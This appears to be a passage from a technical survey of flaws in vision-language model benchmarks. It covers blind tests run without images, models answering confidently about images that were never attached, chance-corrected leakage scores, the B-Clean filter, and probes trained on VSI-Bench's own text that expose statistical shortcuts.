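| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.5 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 0.86 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.7 | 45.4 | 17.8 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 43.5 | 22.1 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.8 | 42.0 | 22.8 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.1 | 40.1 | 18.4 | 0.83 |
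| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0 | 29.5 | 26.2 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.6 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 0.71 |

Every model is most accurate with the true number, which supports the original finding. But the median slopes are much closer to 1 than to 0, so the models use most of the supplied scale on a typical question. They use little of it on a minority of questions. The slope is below 0.5 on 16% to 39% of questions, depending on the model.

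The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 71% of its score in the original test and between 11% and 22% here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8 on the full QuantiPhy benchmark but 50.2 on these questions when it had room to reason. The two studies used different questions, frames and prompts, so we can't tell which change caused the differences in results. Quoting either set of numbers as a fixed property of the models would be unwise.

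Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores highest with true numbers but still loses over 40% of that score at both extremes. It is a small model, though, and neither study includes the stronger 2026 systems in BOP-Refer, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra.

### Reference sizes that make almost no difference

QuantiPhy gives one known value per question, whereas *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several. It has 1,340 questions about 134 photographs of indoor scenes. A typical prompt gives the length of one object, the width of another and the height of a third, and the question is about the size or position of a fourth.

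Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 5,000 similar questions from other rooms. Its MRA, with VSI-Bench's tighter tolerances, rose from 37.0 to 48.6. They then varied the number of reference measurements:

| Reference measurements in the prompt | MRA | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.56 | 0.554 m |
| 2 | 48.26 | 0.539 m |
| 4 | 48.59 | 0.532 m |
| 5 | 46.85 | 0.560 m |

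Xi and colleagues conclude that four references are best and that a fifth may overload the model, but the differences look too small to support that. Compared with none, four references add 1.0 point and five subtract 0.7. With 1,340 questions, the sampling error of each score is roughly one point, so the table is consistent with the references having no effect. Fine-tuning added more than eleven points, so most of what the model learned works without the measurements that the benchmark is built around.

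One explanation is that the model learned how large things usually are. The training reward depends on how close the answer is to the truth, whether or not the model used the references, and the scenes are full of standard furniture and household objects. In one published example, the model compares a paper towel roll with a keyboard and a cup of known size, then uses its knowledge of such objects to estimate a width of 0.2 to 0.3 m. Xi and colleagues present this as a success. They don't specify whether they retrained the model for each row of the table, which makes the explanation harder to judge, since a model trained without references would have had little except typical sizes to learn from.

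Another explanation is that the model can't use a reference object to work out the scale of a scene. Xi and colleagues found that open models tend to compare sizes in pixels and neglect perspective. Suppose a keyboard 0.45 m long is 1 m from the camera and spans 450 pixels, and a bookcase 3 m away spans 300 pixels. Comparing pixels alone gives a width of 0.30 m for the bookcase, but its real width is 0.90 m. A model that makes this mistake gains little from the keyboard's length, and might do better to ignore it and estimate from the typical width of a bookcase.

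People who had the references scored 76.8 on a sample of the questions, so the photographs contain much of the information the models miss. A human score without the references would show whether people need them any more than the models do.

### The same answer from every viewpoint

A model that answers from memory should also change its answer little when the picture changes. Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, call this evidence insensitivity and test for it by asking the same question about images taken from different viewpoints. They marked 176 pairs of regions in 80 indoor and outdoor scenes, showed each pair from 2 to 10 viewpoints, and had models estimate the distance between the two regions in metres. The true distance is the same from every viewpoint, so a good model should also give a steady answer, and steadiness is a warning sign only when the answer is wrong.

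| System | Mean error | Share of answers that are the single most common number | Effective number of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth, a depth estimator without language | 4.59 m | 1% | 450 |
| DepthLM, a VLM trained to estimate depth | 5.77 m | 4% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40% | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.79 m | 56% | 3 |

The effective number of answers is 1 / Σp², where p is the share of each distinct answer. It is 7 for a model that gives seven different numbers equally often. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the same number in 40% of its answers to 1,308 questions. No pair of regions appears more than ten times, so the model must have given that number for more than 50 different pairs.

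Rounding exaggerates the contrast with ZoeDepth, which outputs many decimal places and so rarely repeats an answer. A language model that measured well but rounded to the nearest metre would also repeat answers often. A fairer comparison would round the true distances in the same way and count how often they coincide. But rounding can't explain the errors. Outdoors, where distances are long, Qwen2-VL-7B is off by 16.6 m on average, compared with 1.0 m in one of the indoor datasets.

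Bhat and Yamasaki also examined some of the models' internal representations for pairs of views that produced the same answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the representations differed between the two views, so the model registered the change of viewpoint but still gave the same answer. Bhat and Yamasaki interpret this as a sign of collapse onto a few answers. The evidence is weak, because a model that estimated the distance correctly from both views would show the same pattern. DepthLM, the second most accurate system in the table, shows it too, and its answers are far more varied. The repeated answers and the errors are better evidence of collapse, but they come from fairly small open models, which may not be representative of larger ones.

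### Remembered, mismeasured or disbelieved

In Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well and That's a Roadblock to Autonomy*, QuantiPhy's senior author Ehsan Adeli attributes the results to models relying on "memorized facts". The best support for this comes from the cases where the supplied number has the least influence. Tan and colleagues found a median slope of 0.42 on internet footage and 0.93 on clips with the background removed. Familiar scenes contain objects of familiar size, and removing the background leaves fewer of these cues. Six of their eight models also had slopes below 0.4 when the prompt supplied a speed or an acceleration and the question was about a size, which is often the easiest quantity to remember.

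Physical constants can also act as shortcuts. In one of Li and colleagues' rendered scenes, a basketball accelerates at about 1 m/s², far below normal gravity. ChatGPT-5.1 gave the acceleration as 9.8 m/s² and the speed after 1.5 seconds as 14.7 m/s (9.8 × 1.5), and both answers scored zero.

Weak measurement explains other results better. For the step-by-step column in the first table, the model reports the known quantity in pixels, then the scale, then the unknown quantity in pixels, and then the answer. This method is correct, but 18 of the 21 models scored worse with it than with a direct question. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 27.7 with it, compared with 39.0 when it was given no video. If a model measures that badly, it is sensible for it to use typical sizes instead, so poor measurement may partly explain the reliance on memory.

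Tan and colleagues separated measurement from knowledge of physics by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B about simulated scenes. In one type of question, a sliding block's mass changed, which does not affect its stopping distance. When asked for the ratio between the two distances, both models correctly answered "no change" on all 87 questions of this kind. But when they had to estimate the distance in metres from the video, before and after the change, Gemini's estimates shifted by more than 10% in 95% of cases and Qwen's in 77%, typically by a factor of about two.

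The remaining possibility is that the models disbelieved the number or ignored the instruction to use it. This could explain some of the original test's results, since that prompt didn't warn that the values might be strange. It can't explain slopes below 1 when the models are told in the system message to trust the number, unless they disobey that too. Tan and colleagues also ran a control that only rewrote the reference in another unit, such as 10 mm instead of 1 cm, which left nothing to disbelieve. In the same two models, 13% to 30% of the answers stayed the same, and 40% to 58% changed by more than a factor of two.

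Some of the error in the falsified-number tests must therefore come from unstable arithmetic and unit handling rather than from a preference for familiar sizes. But random instability would push answers up as often as down, and the slopes of all eight models are biased in the same direction, towards the objects' normal sizes. Remembered sizes explain this bias. The unit control provides a baseline for measuring it, because it shows how much a model's answers change when the scene and the supplied quantity stay the same.

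## Blind tests: running the benchmark without the images

A blind test runs a model on a benchmark without its images or videos. This is condition A of the four described earlier, or condition B when the items include metadata, as QuantiPhy's do. The items don't need editing, so one extra run covers thousands of questions. Interpreting the score is harder, because a blind model can be right through knowledge, a cue in the text or luck.

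### From question-only baselines to filters

VQA, a 2015 dataset of questions about pictures, came with baselines that received only the question. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), many questions in the early datasets could be answered from language priors alone, which inflated the scores. To deal with this, VQA v2 (2017) was designed to pair similar pictures that have different answers to the same question. For example, if the question was whether an umbrella is open, one picture would show it open and the other closed.

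Pairing works because a model without the images receives the same text twice. If it gives the same answer both times, it can be right at most once. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), a study of how cues in an image's composition affect visual judgements, uses two-option questions with opposite answers for the two images. Without the images, Qwen3, Qwen2, LLaVA and GPT-4.1 mini all scored exactly 50%, and none answered both questions in any pair correctly. With the images, LLaVA gained less than 4 points, while the others gained 30 to 36.

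Filtering out questions takes less work than finding a second picture for each one. MMStar and MMMU-Pro, both from 2024, were built from existing questions by removing those that text-only language models could answer. Such a filter catches only the questions that models of the time could answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without the images. Newer models know more, and they may also have seen the published questions in training.

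MMStar seems to have aged better, although the evidence comes from weaker models. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano on MMStar's 1,500 four-option questions with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the average accuracy of the three models was the same in both runs. Many of these ties are accidental, because with three models a question has only four possible scores. When Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times, an average of 17.0% of questions tied, 3.2 points below the observed rate. This gap was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where knowledge can most easily replace the image. Only 26 questions were answered correctly by all three models without the image.

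### Blind scores on current benchmarks

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 18 widely used benchmarks, with 23,250 questions in total, in *MMGist*. They gave five models the text of each question without the image and sampled eight answers from each model. Accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has university-level questions from many subjects.

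Guessing accounts for some of a model's score without the images. If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 66.7% corresponds to k = 56%, and 51.2% to k = 35%. These figures are rough because a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, and not every MMMU question has four options. By this estimate, more than half of AI2D still tests little vision.

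Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found that models also scored significantly above chance on six video benchmarks without seeing any video. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of 1,116 science questions, 28 models averaged 35.5% with the images and 21.0% without them.

Some benchmarks pass the blind test. SuperMemory-VQA has 4,853 questions about recordings from smart glasses, such as where the wearer left an object. In *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, the questions and answer options for one of the ten participants. It got 242 of 1,017 right, or 23.8%, where random guessing would give 25%. The sampling error is about 1.4 points, so this is indistinguishable from guessing.

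This was a lenient test, however. Qwen3-8B is small, and a stronger model might notice cues that it missed. Each question also has an "unanswerable" option, which is the sensible choice for a model that has no recording. A model that always chose it would score the share of questions that really are unanswerable, even if the other options contained cues to the correct answers.

Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026), in *RadImageNet-VQA*, tested several VLMs on questions about CT and MRI scans. Without the scans, accuracy fell to about 25% on multiple-choice questions, which is chance, and to between 2% and 10% on open questions. The same test gave 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two older radiology benchmarks. The wrong options probably help keep multiple-choice accuracy at chance. In a question about a disease, they are other diseases of the same body region, so knowing which organ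 the scan shows doesn't eliminate any of them.

GPT-6 Astra is the strongest model with a very low blind score. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks, it scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

Comparing a blind score with chance also requires the right figure for chance. In one task from an October 2026 benchmark of 3D reasoning, models look at two views of an object and count its 10 to 15 blocks. As a control, the benchmark's designers turned the task into a five-option question and always put the correct number third. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images by choosing the third option every time. A habit of choosing the middle option was enough to get this score without discovering the pattern.

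Open questions have a similar weakness. On another task in that benchmark, three models had to give the number of visible floors without seeing the object. They always answered 3 and were right in 43% of cases. The score of the best constant answer is therefore a fairer baseline for open questions than zero, which is often used as the chance level. On VSI-Bench's counting questions, where more than half of the answers are "2", that baseline is above 50%.

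### Answers about images that nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues studied what models do when a user asks about an image without attaching one. They wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates, birds and circuit diagrams. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. This differs from the usual kind of hallucination, where a model adds a false detail when describing an image that exists.

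GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also included a typical benchmark instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

Without the images, the models still gave oddly specific answers. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. Asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish and named two mastheads, but with less reasoning it answered Chinese and quoted some phrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in a retinal photograph that did not exist.

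Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. Answers naming a disease outnumbered "normal" and "no diagnosis" answers combined, and the diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes it more understandable that the model assumed there was one, but a failed upload in a working system could produce the same prompt.

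They then ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six benchmarks without the images. Three of the benchmarks are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts were the ones for the normal test, including phrases such as "based on the microscopy image" and the instruction to choose exactly one option. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

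mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

Asadi and colleagues add that, for every pair of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. This doesn't hold in two cases according to their counts from a later experiment in the same paper, which may have come from a separate run. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of MicroVQA correctly without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

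### Assuming an image and guessing without one

In the normal blind run, the model isn't told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues repeated the run for GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess and a reason. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without this instruction in 23 subject categories, better with it in 5, and equally well in 2.

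They conclude that the model works in two ways. When it assumes there is an image, it constructs a plausible one, and this lets it use patterns in the question that it doesn't use when it deliberately guesses. The drop is good evidence that the wording matters, but the explanation is less certain. The instruction revealed that the image was missing, asked for a guess and asked for a written reason, and any of these could make the model more cautious or change how it reasons. The comparison also covers only one model.

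Screening questions by telling a model to guess will miss some leaks. MicroVQA's designers used this kind of test to remove language shortcuts, yet GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of its questions correctly without images or an instruction to guess, compared with 20% for random guessing. A better default is to keep the normal prompt and remove only the image, so that the two runs differ in one respect and the blind run shows what the model would score without images in the benchmark's ordinary use.

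This includes the benchmark's name if the normal prompt contains it. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate without images when the prompt named the dataset. They suggest that models have learned the patterns of public datasets from training data, which may include leaked test questions.

With the normal prompt, some models refuse to answer when the images are missing. In the MMStar audit, 67.5% of GPT-5 nano's blind answers contained no readable choice, compared with 10.3% when it had the images. For Ristretto-3B, the blind figure was 1.1%. A program that counts refusals as wrong gives GPT-5 nano a low blind score, which makes the benchmark look less answerable without images than it is. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, 380 of GPT-4o's 384 image-free answers in one condition were not in the required format, so its apparent gain of 65.6 points from the images partly reflects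 its willingness to answer.

Models often don't refuse when the image is missing. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, only 9.2% of the answers without images acknowledged that necessary visual evidence was missing. But the rate differs so much between models that a blind score should be reported with the refusal rate. For a model that often refuses, a second run with an instruction to guess is useful. It may underestimate the leakage, but a low estimate is more informative than many refusals.

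### Correcting the mirage score for chance

Lucky guesses raise the mirage score, which can make a benchmark look weak even when it has no leakage. If a model scores 60% with the images on a five-option benchmark without leakage, and 20% by guessing without them, its mirage score is 33%. On a yes/no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, blind guessing scores about 50%, so a model's mirage score can't be much below 50% even if its vision is perfect. A model that guesses both with and without the images has a mirage score of about 100% on any benchmark.

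Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use a corrected version, which subtracts the chance score c from both parts:

blind retention = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Correcting for chance can change the ratio a lot. For a small Qwen model, the uncorrected ratio is 0.83 on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After correction, the ratios are 0.27 and 0.66. The two BLINK figures are compatible only if chance is about three quarters of the model's score with images. The model was therefore not far above guessing even with images, and the uncorrected ratio included correct guesses as if they showed an ability to answer without them.

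The counts that Asadi and colleagues publish allow the same correction for two benchmarks with five options, where c is 20%.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
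| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

The main finding holds for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which keep more than half of their above-chance accuracy without the images. Gemini 3 Pro keeps only a quarter to a third. The fraction kept is unstable when a model barely beats chance with the images, because the denominator is then close to zero.

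### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, to repair existing benchmarks. Each model being compared first answers the benchmark's questions without the images. The filter removes every question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. Asadi and colleagues applied the filter with three models. They left out an optional step that also removes questions a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark's own text.

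| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 correct without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro correct without images | Gemini 3 Pro correct without images | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 829 | 858 | 772 | 428 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 877 | 984 | 758 | 514 |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 456 | 468 | 335 | 240 |

The filter removes about three quarters of each benchmark, but lucky guesses could account for much of this. If a five-option benchmark were clean and the three models guessed independently, each model would miss a given question with probability 0.8, and all three would miss it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The filter would still remove the other 49% of questions. It would remove 58% with four options, the number Asadi and colleagues give for MMMU-Pro, and 27% with ten, the maximum in the published MMMU-Pro.

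Models don't guess independently, so the filter removes fewer sound questions than it would if they did. In the MMStar audit, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. If three models always made the same guess, the filter would remove only 20% of a clean five-option benchmark. The filter removed 77% of MicroVQA, well above what either identical or independent guesses would produce, so the benchmark does leak. But the filter also discards many sound questions.

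The counts also suggest that MicroVQA doesn't divide neatly into leaky and clean questions. The three models averaged 40% without images. If a quarter of the questions revealed the answer to all three models and they guessed independently on the rest, they would average the same 40%, and the filter would keep about 398 questions. It kept 240, close to the 219 that would remain if each model's correct answers fell at random among the questions. The text of most questions may narrow five options to two or three, among which the models choose differently. Alternatively, each model may have learned, or memorized, different answers.

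Removing the questions that a model answers correctly without the image also lowers its score artificially. Suppose a test has 100 five-option questions with no leaked answers, and a model can read the answer from the image in 50 of them. On the other 50, it gives the same answer with or without the image and is right on 10, so its score is 60%. Filtering removes those 10 questions, along with 10 of the readable ones that the model also guesses correctly without the image. It then gets 40 of the remaining 80 right, which lowers its score to 50%.

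This probably explains part of GPT-5.1's drop on MicroVQA from 61.5% to 15.4% with the images present, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute and recommend using them to compare the models that took part in the filtering. They note that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. But in both cases only second and third place swapped, and the new gaps (1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514) are well within sampling error.

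A filter that averages over many answers discards fewer sound questions. Yuan and colleagues removed a question when more than 50% of the 40 blind answers to it were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of their pool. Even if each of the five models repeated one fixed guess eight times, a clean four-option question would be removed only if at least three models guessed right, which has a chance of about 10%. Later steps removed questions that were too easy or faulty. The ranking of 27 models on the remaining 7,262 questions was almost the same as on the full pool, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Leaky questions had inflated the scores without changing the order much, although a high correlation is easier to get when the models differ as widely in ability as these did.

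Repeating the blind run also helps separate lucky guesses from tasks that a model can reliably answer without the image. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* at least once in three blind attempts, but only 4 in all three. In one lucky pass, the model correctly answered "no" when asked whether a seated musician could reach the conductor, and added that the conductor was too far away. Applying a filter like B-Clean to all three attempts would have removed all 67 tasks, though nearly all of them are probably fine.

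### What a blind test cannot show

A blind test doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. A model given the labelled photosynthesis diagram from the first section may read the label, rely on school biology or do both, and its answer is the same in each case. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images, and their experiments couldn't show that.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it had used the image. Because an answer alone doesn't show this, they used a proxy, counting an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. Simple classifiers could often predict this label from the model's internal activity while the image was present. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from the text alone and others from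 an imagined picture. The proxy is imperfect because a model may use similar words whether it reads the image correctly or recalls the same fact.

An easier check, used in paired benchmarks, is to change the image and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Ye and colleagues built pairs of coordinate plots where the question stays the same and one point moves, and they gave credit only when a model answered both correctly. A model that ignores the plots gives the same answer twice and scores zero. Without images, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on open questions from an ordinary training set, but it scored zero on the plots. So its high blind score on the ordinary questions was largely due to the questions themselves.

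A blind test also can't show why a model succeeds. Piercy and colleagues note that a score above chance could come from general knowledge, flawed questions or earlier exposure to the test, and they decline to call it memorization without further proof. Designers need to know the cause before they repair a question, because better wrong options may fix a flawed question but do little for one whose answer the model has memorized.

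Finally, as with the box photograph in the first section, a low blind score is no evidence that the image is enough to answer the question. On RadImageNet-VQA, the models scored between 26% and 47% on multiple-choice questions about diseases with the scans, not far above the 25% without them. The models may be bad at reading scans, or a single image may not be enough to identify the disease, and the blind score would be the same in either case. Of the 303 MMStar questions where the images made no difference, all three models got the same 164 wrong with and without the images. Filters such as B-Clean keep questions like these, including any with a wrong answer key, because a blind model rarely matches a wrong key.

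Yuan and colleagues looked for such questions directly. In a pool of 23,250, they found 695 that none of the 12 models they tested answered correctly when given the images. Human reviewers found that 27.8% of these were defective, with problems such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or scoring rules that rejected correct answers.

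## Probes trained on the benchmark's own text

Two benchmarks can give similar scores in a blind test and still differ in how much a model could learn to answer without the images. Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, scores 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training it on other questions from the same benchmark, still without images, raises its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. The text of VSI-Bench must therefore contain patterns that Qwen2-7B had not already learned. For example, most answers to its counting questions are "2", which a model can learn only by seeing those answers.

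An untrained blind test measures only what a model has already learned. It misses other patterns in the questions, which matter because researchers often train models on questions made in the same way as the test. Brown and colleagues therefore propose that designers train a probe on the test set before releasing the benchmark. They first posted the method in November 2025 and later revised it.

### How the Test-set Stress-Test works

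On VSI-Bench, the Test-set Stress-Test (TsT) has four steps:

1. Split the 5,130 questions at random into five folds of 1,026.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B on four of the folds, using the questions, answer options and keyed answers but no video.
3. Score the tuned model on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Start again from the original Qwen2-7B with a different fold held out, until every question has a score.

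For a multiple-choice question x, the bias score s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the option marked correct. For a numerical question, it is the mean relative accuracy (MRA) of the model's answer. The TsT score is the average of s(x) over all the questions. Subtracting the untrained model's score from it gives the gain from training.

Suppose the untrained model gives the keyed option of one question a probability of 0.25, and the tuned model gives it 0.70. On a second question, about general knowledge, both models give the keyed option 0.70. Both questions have a bias score of 0.70, because a model can answer either without the image. Only the first question has a gain (0.45), so only its answer depends on something the model learned from the benchmark.

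The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench, so it is practical to run before release. But the TsT score doesn't predict how a model would do in a blind test, because the probe trains on keyed answers that a model under evaluation never sees. The score estimates how much can be learned from the benchmark's text, and a stronger probe might find more.

### Statistical and knowledge-based shortcuts

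| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
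| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The gains come from unrounded scores. GPT-4o's column is the percentage of correct answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the Qwen columns.

Models can answer some VSI-Bench and MMMU questions without the images. The shortcuts in VSI-Bench are statistical and come from regularities in the benchmark's questions and answers. Those in MMMU are mostly knowledge-based, meaning the model can answer from what it learned in earlier training. GPT-4o gets more than half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on the text of some MMMU questions hardly improves its accuracy on the rest.

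Brown and colleagues found the same split when they compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM, built on language models of three sizes. On MMMU, the blind score rose with the size of the language model, and the increase was larger than the gain from adding the image. On VSI-Bench, the blind score stayed flat. Larger language models contain more of the chemistry and history that help on MMMU, but no more information about how often VSI-Bench's answer is "2".

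Designers can remove a statistical shortcut by balancing the answers. Balancing does not fix a question whose answer is in a textbook, so designers have to rewrite or drop it.

The near-zero gain on MMMU is less certain than it seems. The gain is 5.4 points when measured by how often the model's first choice is the keyed option. The probe also has fewer than 700 MMMU questions to train on in each round, compared with about 4,100 on VSI-Bench, so it has less chance to learn a pattern. The CV-Bench gain is uncertain too. Before training on the benchmark's text, Qwen2-7B often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit of a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would come from learning the answer format. Even without a change in scoring, the gain varies between about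 13 and 18 points across reruns.

### What the probe learns

Brown and colleagues also built a simpler probe, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are hand-chosen features, such as the type of object in the question and the average answer for that type in the training folds. It trains in seconds, and researchers can see which features it uses.

The clearest case is questions about an object's longest side, where the forest scores 61.4 without any video, compared with 29.9 for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. The average size of the object's category accounts for 0.968 of the forest's total feature importance. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so an answer of 90 cm is nearly always within 10% of the correct one. Kettles are also predictable (23.8 cm, standard deviation 1.5 cm), but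 radiators are not (146 cm, standard deviation 110 cm).

For comparison, *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt VSI-Bench with corrected measurements and more varied answers, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 64.6 on the same type of question with the video. The forest has the advantage of being trained on other answers from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 may well have measured the objects, but a score in the sixties can't show that it did.

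Counting answers are about as predictable. According to *ReVSI*, a model that always answers "2" scores 62 on VSI-Bench's counting questions. That answer is exactly right for 53% of them, and the other nine points are partial credit. Under VSI-Bench's tolerances, "2" gets 0.4 when the true count is 3, because it is 33% off, and nothing when the true count is 4 or more. The true count must therefore be 3 for about 23% of the questions.

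*ReVSI* reports that, with the video, Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.3 on these questions and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, both below the score for the constant answer, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 74.0. On the rebuilt counting questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Qwen3-VL-32B, at 60.1 to 46.9. The shortcut does not explain all of this change, because *ReVSI* also corrected wrong counts in the answer key, and a model that counted correctly would have lost points under the original key.

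CV-Bench has questions about which of two objects is nearer to the camera. Books are nearer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are nearer in none of the 42 that mention them. This probably reflects how people furnish and photograph rooms, with books on a table in front and bookcases against the far wall. A model that has learned this pattern can answer most of these book and bookcase questions without judging depth.

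Some patterns in VSI-Bench are weaker. In its questions about the order in which objects appear, certain objects tend to come early or late. Room sizes roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so a model can use a single good guess for any room it can't see.

A probe like the forest can suffer from answer leakage. Suppose one of its features is how often the keyed answer to a question was also correct for the same pair of objects elsewhere. Computing that feature for a held-out question requires its keyed answer, so the feature would leak information about the answer the probe is supposed to predict. Brown and colleagues excluded such features from their results. As a simple test, they suggest shuffling the held-out answers and confirming that no feature changes.

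*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's own answers. With these averages, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's score on questions about the distance between objects rose from 0.14 to 0.61. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the forest's score, because typical sizes also give a model the scale of a scene, as in QuantiPhy. Some of the gain may therefore come from better use of the video.

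### Learning the patterns from other data

A model can also learn the patterns behind the TsT gain from legitimate training data. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms from the same three scan datasets, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, which on its own would look like a large improvement in spatial reasoning, but it also rose by 18.8 points without the video.

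*ReVSI* suggests that published models have benefited in this way. VST-7B, a model trained for spatial reasoning, scores 65.2 on VSI-Bench, while the model it started from scores 32.6. On the rebuilt benchmark, VST-7B scores 46.4 and its starting model again scores 32.6, so the gain falls from 32.6 points to 13.8. *ReVSI* attributes the drop to the biased answers and to errors in the room scans that supplied the training data, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

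It also tested the models on videos in which no frame shows the object in question, so the correct count is always 0. People answered all of these questions correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 74.0% correctly, and none of the six models with specialised spatial training got more than 8.1%. Part of the reason may be that VSI-Bench leaves out objects that occur only once, so its counting answers start at 2. Most of the specialised models trained on questions made in the same way, so they would have had little reason to learn that 0 is a possible answer. Ruling out 0 for that reason would itself be a statistical shortcut, and it would hide whatever these models did notice in the video.

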